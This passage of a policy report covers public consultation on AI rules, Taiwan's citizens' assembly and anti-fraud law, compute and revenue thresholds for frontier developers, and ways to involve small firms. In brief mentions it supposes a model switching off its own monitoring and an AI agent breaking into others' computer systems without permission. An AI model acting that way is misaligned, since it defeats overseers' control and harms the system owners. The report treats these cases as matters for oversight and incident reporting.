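Economic costs were the main concern in 63% of industry's claims but only 7% of individuals'. Labour unions focused most on safety (39%), law firms on legal questions (67%), and advocacy groups on the environment (44%). An agency that heard only from companies would learn much more about costs than about accidents at work.

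Agencies also used some of the comments they received. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies had changed or added. They judged that agencies had adopted the wording of 11% of the comments matched to changed provisions and 26% of those matched to new ones. In a further 12% and 32% of cases, respectively, the agency had responded to the substance in its own words. Human reviewers confirmed only 80% of the wording matches they checked, so the true figures for wording may be closer to 9% and 21%. These percentages cover only comments that the researchers could match to a changed or new provision, so they don't show how likely any given comment is to succeed. Agencies might also have made some of the changes anyway.

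The two studies cover different kinds of consultation, which helps reconcile their findings. The American consultation on model weights led to a report for the White House, whereas the comments in DOCKET mostly concern proposed regulations, where the law requires agencies to answer significant objections. People can say more about a specific text than about 52 open questions, and officials find it harder to ignore what they say. New York's power to write detailed regulations for frontier AI may soon give the public such a text to comment on.

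Aaronson and Moreno recommend using language models to analyse large numbers of public comments, and at least seven federal agencies already report using AI tools to help with this. But when Spangher and colleagues asked five models to write their own feedback on proposed rules, only 18–30% of the models' points matched anything a real commenter had said. Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models' feedback agreed least with that of labour unions. Instructing the models to write as union members made little difference for most of them.

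This experiment tested how well models imitate comments, which is a different task from summarising them, and stronger models have appeared since. Its results are still a good reason not to replace a real consultation with a simulated one.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly avoids relying on whoever happens to see an announcement. The organisers invite people at random and give them time to learn about a subject before asking what they think. Taiwan held one online on 23 March 2024, about how large internet platforms should use AI to keep information accurate and trustworthy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes the process:

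1. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to people at random and received 1,760 valid replies.
2. The organisers chose participants from these volunteers to match the population by age, gender and region. They also recruited some digital professionals separately.
3. Participants received a handbook, which experts had reviewed, with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. On the day, 447 people discussed the proposals in 44 small groups. Software managed their speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk.
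5. The groups put their most important questions to a panel of experts.
6. Participants answered survey questions before and after the discussions, so the organisers could see which opinions had changed.

Many assemblies last several days and end with a vote on joint recommendations. Taiwan's took one afternoon and used deliberative polling, which focuses on how participants' opinions change.

The invitations were random, but the sample was imperfect. People chose whether to take part, and fewer than 1% of those who got a text message replied. About 88% of participants had a college or graduate degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of about 54%. People with less education, who may be more vulnerable to online fraud, were underrepresented.

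The discussion changed some minds. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%, which suggests that many participants discovered drawbacks they hadn't thought of. An ordinary opinion poll would have missed this. But support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI fell only from 90% to 86%, so legislators would have learned almost the same thing from a poll on that question.

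### Did the assembly change Taiwan's law?

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says the assembly led to a law against fraudulent online advertising. Scammers were using AI to make fake videos of famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive, offering investment advice. Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, writes that the government asked randomly selected citizens what to do, and that "within months" a new law had unanimous support in parliament. In another account, Tang reports that more than 85% of participants were happy with a package of measures, and adds, "So, it became law."

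The law is fairly strict. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, large platforms must verify who places and pays for an advertisement, label AI-generated likenesses of people, and remove suspected scams within 24 hours of learning about them. A platform that doesn't remove a scam may, along with the advertiser, have to compensate the victims. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta about $34,000 over two advertisements that didn't disclose who was behind them.

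The order of events makes it harder to say how much the assembly contributed:

- In October 2023 the interior ministry announced that platforms would face fines if they didn't remove fake investment advertisements promptly after a police notice, according to Taipei Times' *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*.
- On 7 March 2024 Tang told legislators that amendments to a cybersecurity law would let the government regulate large advertising platforms, as Taipei Times (2024) reported.
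- On 23 March the assembly met.
- On 9 May the cabinet approved an anti-fraud package covering advertising platforms, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024).
- On 12 July the legislature passed the bill, as Chung (2024) reported in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*.

One of the law's central duties, removing scams within 24 hours, therefore existed in a narrower form before the assembly, and the ministry already wanted more power over platforms. The Ministry of Digital Affairs claims less than Tang does, describing the draft law in its report as matching what the public wanted but not as a result of the assembly. The assembly probably had a smaller effect than Tang describes. It may have changed some details, and it probably made the bill easier to defend, since ministers could point to strong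 support from people who had heard both sides.

Tang also writes that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025, and elsewhere cites an official figure of a 94% fall in deepfake investment scams. Even if that figure is right, it is better evidence about the law than about the assembly. According to Focus Taiwan, legislators were still urging the ministry in December 2025 to strengthen its oversight of advertising platforms.

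The same ministry had held workshops on the future of AI in Taipei and Tainan in August and September 2023. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* reports their conclusions, including that AI will change working conditions and that people must keep learning new skills. The ministry doesn't connect the workshops with any law, and their advice seems too broad to have helped a legislator. The 2024 assembly considered specific measures, such as fines and labels, while the government was preparing a bill.

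### Objections to citizens' assemblies

Assemblies take a lot of time. If Taiwan's afternoon assembly lasted four hours, the participants alone spent about 1,800 hours on it, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. Organisers also have to write the handbook, find experts and run the surveys. That much work is practical for a big question such as how much risk frontier developers may take, but not for every change to a reporting form.

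A more serious problem is that whoever sets the questions can influence the answers. In Taiwan's survey, 85% of participants agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for improving information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, although only one can have primary responsibility. A minister could quote either result. Asking participants to choose between the two would have produced a much more useful answer.

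Barnett and colleagues faced similar choices when they asked laypeople how to prevent harms from AI in the media. An expert on their team replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that seemed better suited to policy, and the researchers left out suggestions that weren't policies, such as asking families to help people addicted to AI content. These decisions were reasonable, but they affected which ideas could reach a policymaker. An assembly on frontier AI would need even more care, because developers would supply much of the evidence. Letting companies, critics and independent experts check the handbook would help.

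Nobody elected the 447 people in Taiwan, and voters can't remove them if their advice turns out badly. This is a good argument against the top level of the participation scale, where the government must do what participants decide, but a weaker one against asking for advice. In Taiwan, the elected legislature still passed the law. A government could keep that arrangement and promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a set date, with reasons for any it rejects. That would also prevent officials from holding an assembly for show and then ignoring it.

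### Influence from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies can influence the rules in ways that other citizens can't. Because they build and test the models, they are much harder to dismiss as uninformed than outside critics are. They would also be hard to replace if many of them left. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

The letter's effect is hard to determine. Two months later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly backing steps to slow AI development, but the Hugging Face intrusion had also happened in July and would have given them a reason to do so anyway. The signatories also aren't a sample of the public. They chose to sign, and many AI employees own shares whose value depends on what regulators do. Their concern is more believable because signing might cost them money, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much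 risk everyone else should accept.

A letter can show legislators that many employees are worried, though it doesn't give investigators something to check the way one employee's report of a skipped test would. But SB 53's whistleblower rules don't cover an engineer outside the risk team who notices that a model has switched off its monitoring. Extending those rules to everyone who works on frontier models would let officials hear from many more people who know what happens inside the companies.

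## How can regulators involve smaller and newer developers?

Regulation can shut out a small developer if complying with a rule costs more than the firm can pay, or if the consultation on the rule takes more time than its staff can spare. These problems need different remedies. A start-up that is invited to a workshop may still be unable to afford an audit. If officials exempt it from the audit, they still need a way to learn what it knows, for instance about how people adapt and misuse freely available models.

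### Why the same duty costs a small firm more

Some costs of obeying a law hardly depend on a firm's size. Every firm needs someone to read the law, write the documents and answer the regulator's letters. Let $F$ be this fixed cost per year, $R$ the firm's annual revenue, and $v$ the compliance costs that grow in line with revenue, as a share of it. Then

$$\text{compliance cost as a share of revenue} = \frac{F}{R} + v$$

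Suppose the fixed cost of complying with a law is $400,000 and the other compliance costs come to 0.1% of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $4 million spends 10.1% of it on compliance. A company with revenue of $40 billion spends 0.101%, so the start-up's share is a hundred times larger.

Those costs are invented. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the European Parliament and Council concede that the Act's actual burden has been heavier than they expected, but they don't quantify it there. California's estimate for registering private auditors covers only the state's own costs.

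European legislators blame technical standards that arrived late and national authorities that weren't ready. A firm that has a duty but no standard has to pay lawyers to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and a wrong guess hurts a small firm most. Publishing the standards before the duties begin would help small firms without reducing safety.

The Omnibus also cuts paperwork for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Small and medium-sized companies, and firms that have just outgrown that category, can describe their systems on a simplified form that outside assessors must accept. They must still protect people to the same standard. This helps a start-up that sells medical software but has little to do with the duties on frontier models. Legislators usually limit those duties by setting thresholds.

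### Three ways to measure a developer

A threshold can depend on the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or its spending on research. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training. Revenue and spending are better guides to what the developer can afford.

| | EU, for systemic-risk duties | California | Anthropic's proposal |
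|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Money | No test | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties only | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Models below the computing line | The Commission can designate them | Legislators would have to change the law | A capability test might come later |

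The EU also has a much lower threshold. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can, for example, generate language or turn text into images. Providers of such models have basic duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 51*), which triggers the systemic-risk duties.

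California's threshold counts any later training by the developer. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on its main training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. This partly answers Ball's complaint that older thresholds overlook reasoning models, though a reasoning model is covered only if its total is large enough.

California's revenue test counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whereas Anthropic (2026) would count only revenue from AI. A retailer with $60 billion in sales that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would therefore face California's heaviest duties. Anthropic's proposal would not cover it if it earned $100 million from AI and spent $700 million on AI research.

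Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue threshold. In July 2025 it proposed about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The higher threshold exempts more mid-sized companies, though the rules could still cover those that spend heavily on research.

### Three invented developers

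Consider how these thresholds would treat three made-up developers.

- The start-up takes a model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^23 operations of its own, so that the model reads medical records better. It earns $4 million a year.
- The open-weight developer lets anyone download its model's weights. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $400 million on research.
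- The large company trained its model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It earns $50 billion a year, including $10 billion from AI.

| | EU | California | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | No duties as a model provider | Not covered | Not covered |
| Open-weight developer | Systemic-risk duties | Light duties | Not covered |
| Large company | Systemic-risk duties | Heaviest duties | Covered |

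The start-up is the easiest case because it used only about 0.3% of the computing power that went into the original model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model usually becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Firms often can't find out how much power the original took, so the guidelines let them compare their own training with a fixed figure instead. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A firm that exceeds the threshold with such a model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

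But the thresholds would probably still exempt the start-up if it used its 10^23 operations to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Lowering them enough to catch this firm would also catch many harmless adaptations. Legislators could address this more precisely by forbidding anyone, regardless of size, to release a powerful model after deliberately removing its safeguards.

The most serious gap concerns the open-weight developer. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the statute, reproduced in AGORA, gives smaller frontier developers some duties too. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. They don't have to write a safety framework or publish any risk assessment. Anthropic's proposal would place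 no requirements on this developer, even though nobody can recall its model after people have downloaded it.

The usual reason for exempting a firm like this is that it can't afford the duties. If safety testing cost $4 million a year, that would be 10% of its revenue but only 1% of its research budget. Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford if it gives its main product away. The EU avoids this mistake by having no revenue test. It excuses open-source providers from some documentation but not from the systemic-risk duties.

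The EU's approach has the opposite fault of covering models that may be harmless. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had taken more than 10^26 operations to train and about fifteen had taken between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold covers all of them, including any that have fallen well behind the frontier. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will reject arguments it finds too weakly supported, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. Making a good case takes lawyers and test results, so large companies can use this exception more easily than small ones.

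### What happens as training becomes cheaper

Training can become cheaper because computing power costs less or because better methods need less of it. If a rule applies above a fixed amount of computing power, the first change can bring more developers under the rule, while the second may let developers train equally capable models without reaching the threshold.

As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms can afford to train models that exceed a regulatory threshold based on computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, so a threshold based on operations alone would reach much smaller developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have exempted them, because it covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train.

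When methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models below the line. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given level of skill halves every eight months. If a model needs $C_0$ operations today, an equally capable model in $t$ months will need

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

The large company's model took 4 × 10^26 operations. At this rate, anyone could match it with 10^26 operations after 16 months and with 10^25 after about 43 months. California's duties would stop applying to new models with these skills after 16 months, even if the large company built them, because the company's safety framework has to cover only models above 10^26. The EU's presumption would apply to such models for a little over two years longer.

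Legislators have tried to write rules that cover cheaper models. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered cheap models made by distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators were reacting to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more. The provision would have missed small models made in other ways, and New York dropped it. A bill in Michigan would instead cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing, if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year.

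A simpler answer is to review the law's definitions regularly. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them. It has to consider the views of academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. But it can only recommend, so a new kind of dangerous model could go uncovered while legislators debate. The European Commission can designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria it considers, such as the model's size, its training data and the computing power used.

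Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would measure danger more directly, but a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied. Large companies would run those tests anyway, but a small one might have to hire experts just to prove it was exempt. A public institute could run a first round of tests for small developers for free.

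### Who benefits from protecting innovation?

Large companies can point to small ones to argue for weaker rules that mostly benefit the large companies. Dickinson's warning that large companies will shape technology laws to suit themselves applies equally to exemptions, because a few companies have a lot to gain while the downsides are spread thinly over everyone else.

One way to test a proposal meant to help smaller companies is to check who would receive the relief. Only smaller companies can use the Omnibus's simplified form, so that measure does what its supporters claim. The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The legislators said this duty was a burden "particularly for smaller enterprises", but they relaxed it for every company. Helping small firms didn't require relaxing it for larger ones, though there may be other good reasons for that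 change, such as the different needs of different employers.

Other critics argue that exemptions leave dangerous models unregulated. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so. California's legislators accepted part of this argument in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may need further legislation.

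A company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, but that doesn't mean a ten-person firm should have the same duties as OpenAI. Cheap duties, such as reporting a serious incident, can apply to everyone who trains or modifies a capable model. Expensive ones, such as a yearly outside audit, can depend on what the model can do, and the government can help pay when a small developer has a dangerous model. This would cost public money, but probably much less than leaving the model untested.

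### Hearing from firms with no policy staff

A consultation that is open to everyone can still exclude most small firms. Suppose it takes 60 hours to read a long technical draft, work out what it means for the firm and write a reply. Commenting on all three drafts of the EU's code of practice would then have taken 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work for one person. A large company can give this job to its policy team, but in a start-up the person who does it is probably also writing the software.

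The campaigners who investigated the drafting of the code also counted small and medium-sized companies among the groups with limited access, as Kroet reported.

Regulators can reduce the work of responding by asking each firm a few short questions about what it knows, instead of the 52 sub-questions in the American consultation on model weights. For example, a start-up that adapts models could explain in a phone call what records it keeps when its system does something unexpected and how long it would take to find them.

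Paying small firms for their time would make a bigger difference. Paying 40 of them $1,000 each for a few hours' help would cost a regulator $40,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a badly designed rule. The fee should be the same whatever a firm thinks of the proposal, and the regulator should choose at random from the firms that qualify, so it can't fill the list with supporters.

Sector panels can deal with harder questions over several meetings. A panel of medical software firms will notice problems that a general meeting would miss, such as a reporting form that requires confidential patient data. But a permanent panel may end up with only the few founders who enjoy policy work, so its members should change every year or two.

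A representative can speak for many firms that have no time to attend. Regulators need to ask who pays that representative, because an association could have 500 start-ups as members and still get most of its budget from two frontier developers. A regulator could reserve some seats for groups that take no money from large AI companies. Publishing the other groups' major funders would at least let people judge whose views they are hearing.

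### Getting answers from a regulator

Firms can also ask the regulator what the law requires, and a help desk suits simple questions. The European Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk, where pages such as *Article 51* show the current law and mark what the Omnibus changed, so a small firm does not have to piece the text together from two long documents.

Advance guidance is better for questions that many firms share. For example, a start-up can check whether the rule about one third of the original computing power applies to it with a single division. But the guidelines came out only shortly before the duties began in August 2025, so firms that had to plan earlier did so without them.

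A firm whose product raises questions that guidance can't settle can test it in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which the regulator helps the firm and sometimes relaxes certain rules. Under the AI Act, taking part is voluntary, and the firm and the regulator agree on a plan and a time limit. The plan may include tests with real users before the product goes on sale.

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016 and reports studies suggesting that sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty and raised investment in financial technology. This is encouraging, but a sandbox's effect is easy to overestimate if the regulator picks promising firms. Suppose 60% of the firms in a sandbox later raise money, compared with 40% of the firms it rejected. If 55% of the admitted firms would have raised money anyway, the sandbox added only five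 percentage points, not 20. Comparing firms that entered early with similar firms that entered later would give a fairer estimate. Even a large rise in investment wouldn't show that the products had become safer.

Europe has been slow to build its AI sandboxes. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one running, five other countries were setting theirs up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that there was still only one in May 2026. The Omnibus then moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three difficulties for governments: building the capacity to run a sandbox, coordinating with others, and making it attractive to firms.

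Even a small sandbox can help firms outside it if the regulator publishes what it learns. Spain's took in only 12 high-risk systems, but in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines based on what it had learned from them. If other regulators keep their lessons private, their sandboxes will mostly provide free advice to the few companies admitted.

Marcelin also warns that national sandboxes could compete harmfully, with developers choosing the least strict one, especially if some countries give their authorities much less money than others. To address this, the Omnibus provides for closer coordination and lets countries run a sandbox jointly.

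It also allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. This may help fewer start-ups than it seems to, because the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would usually have to apply to a national sandbox. The open-weight developer could use the AI Office's sandbox if it also sold a system based on its own model.

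### A consultation on one reporting duty

Suppose a regulator wants to propose that when a developer learns its AI agent has gotten into someone else's computer system without permission, in testing or in use, the developer must report it within five days. The EU's code sets the same limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to CSIS. The duty would apply to developers of every size, since a small firm's agent could do just as much damage to a victim. The regulator hasn't yet decided whether to cover firms that only adapt a model.

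| When | Whom the regulator asks | What it asks | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | The draft duty, two pages of reasons, and a list of points still open |
| Weeks 2–4 | 15 small developers, chosen at random and paid | Could your records show an intrusion? Who would write the report? | Notes of each interview, without names |
| Weeks 2–4 | Every large frontier developer | How many intrusions did you have last year, and how long did you take to find each one? | The written answers, without security secrets |
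| Weeks 3–5 | Website operators and past victims | What did you need to know, and how soon? | A summary that the participants have checked |
| Weeks 2–9 | Anyone | Five short questions about the open points | Every reply, with the sender's main funders |
| Week 10 | Ten small firms and five large ones | How long does it take you to complete the form for three invented incidents? | The times, grouped by size of firm |
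| Weeks 13–15 | Anyone | Do the changes create new problems? | A revised draft with every change marked |
| Week 18 | Nobody | Nothing further | The final duty and a written reply |

Fifteen interviews would probably be enough to reveal a common problem. If one small developer in five can't tell whether its agent has broken into anything, the chance that 15 randomly chosen firms include none with this problem is $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5%. Finding the firms would take more work. The regulator could look through websites where developers share models, and ask cloud companies to pass on an invitation to their customers.

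If the large developers' answers show that they took an average of two months to find their own intrusions, a five-day deadline that starts on discovery won't give much early warning. The regulator might then add a duty to keep records and check them every week. That would change small firms' costs, so the regulator should ask the paid group about it before publishing the revised draft.

The trial of the form shows whether complying with the duty takes as little time as the regulator believes. The regulator should decide in advance what result would lead it to change the form. For example, it might promise to shorten the form if the typical small firm needs more than four hours per incident. Suppose small firms take nine hours, mainly because the form requires a full technical explanation. The regulator could ask for three facts within five days (what happened, who was affected and whether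 the agent still has access) and allow another 20 days for the explanation. Victims would still be warned, and no firm would need an exemption.

In its written reply, the regulator should answer each open point separately, giving the old and new wording, the names of those who asked for a change, and the reasons for its decision. One entry might read: "Twelve firms asked for ten days instead of five. We kept five days for the first notice because hospitals told us they needed to change passwords quickly." The regulator should also give the expected cost for a small firm and a large one, and state what it still doesn't know.

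A year later, the regulator should publish how many reports came from firms of each size. If large firms sent 60 and small firms sent none, the small firms may have had no intrusions, or they may have had some without noticing. The regulator could find out by offering to check a few small firms' records for free.
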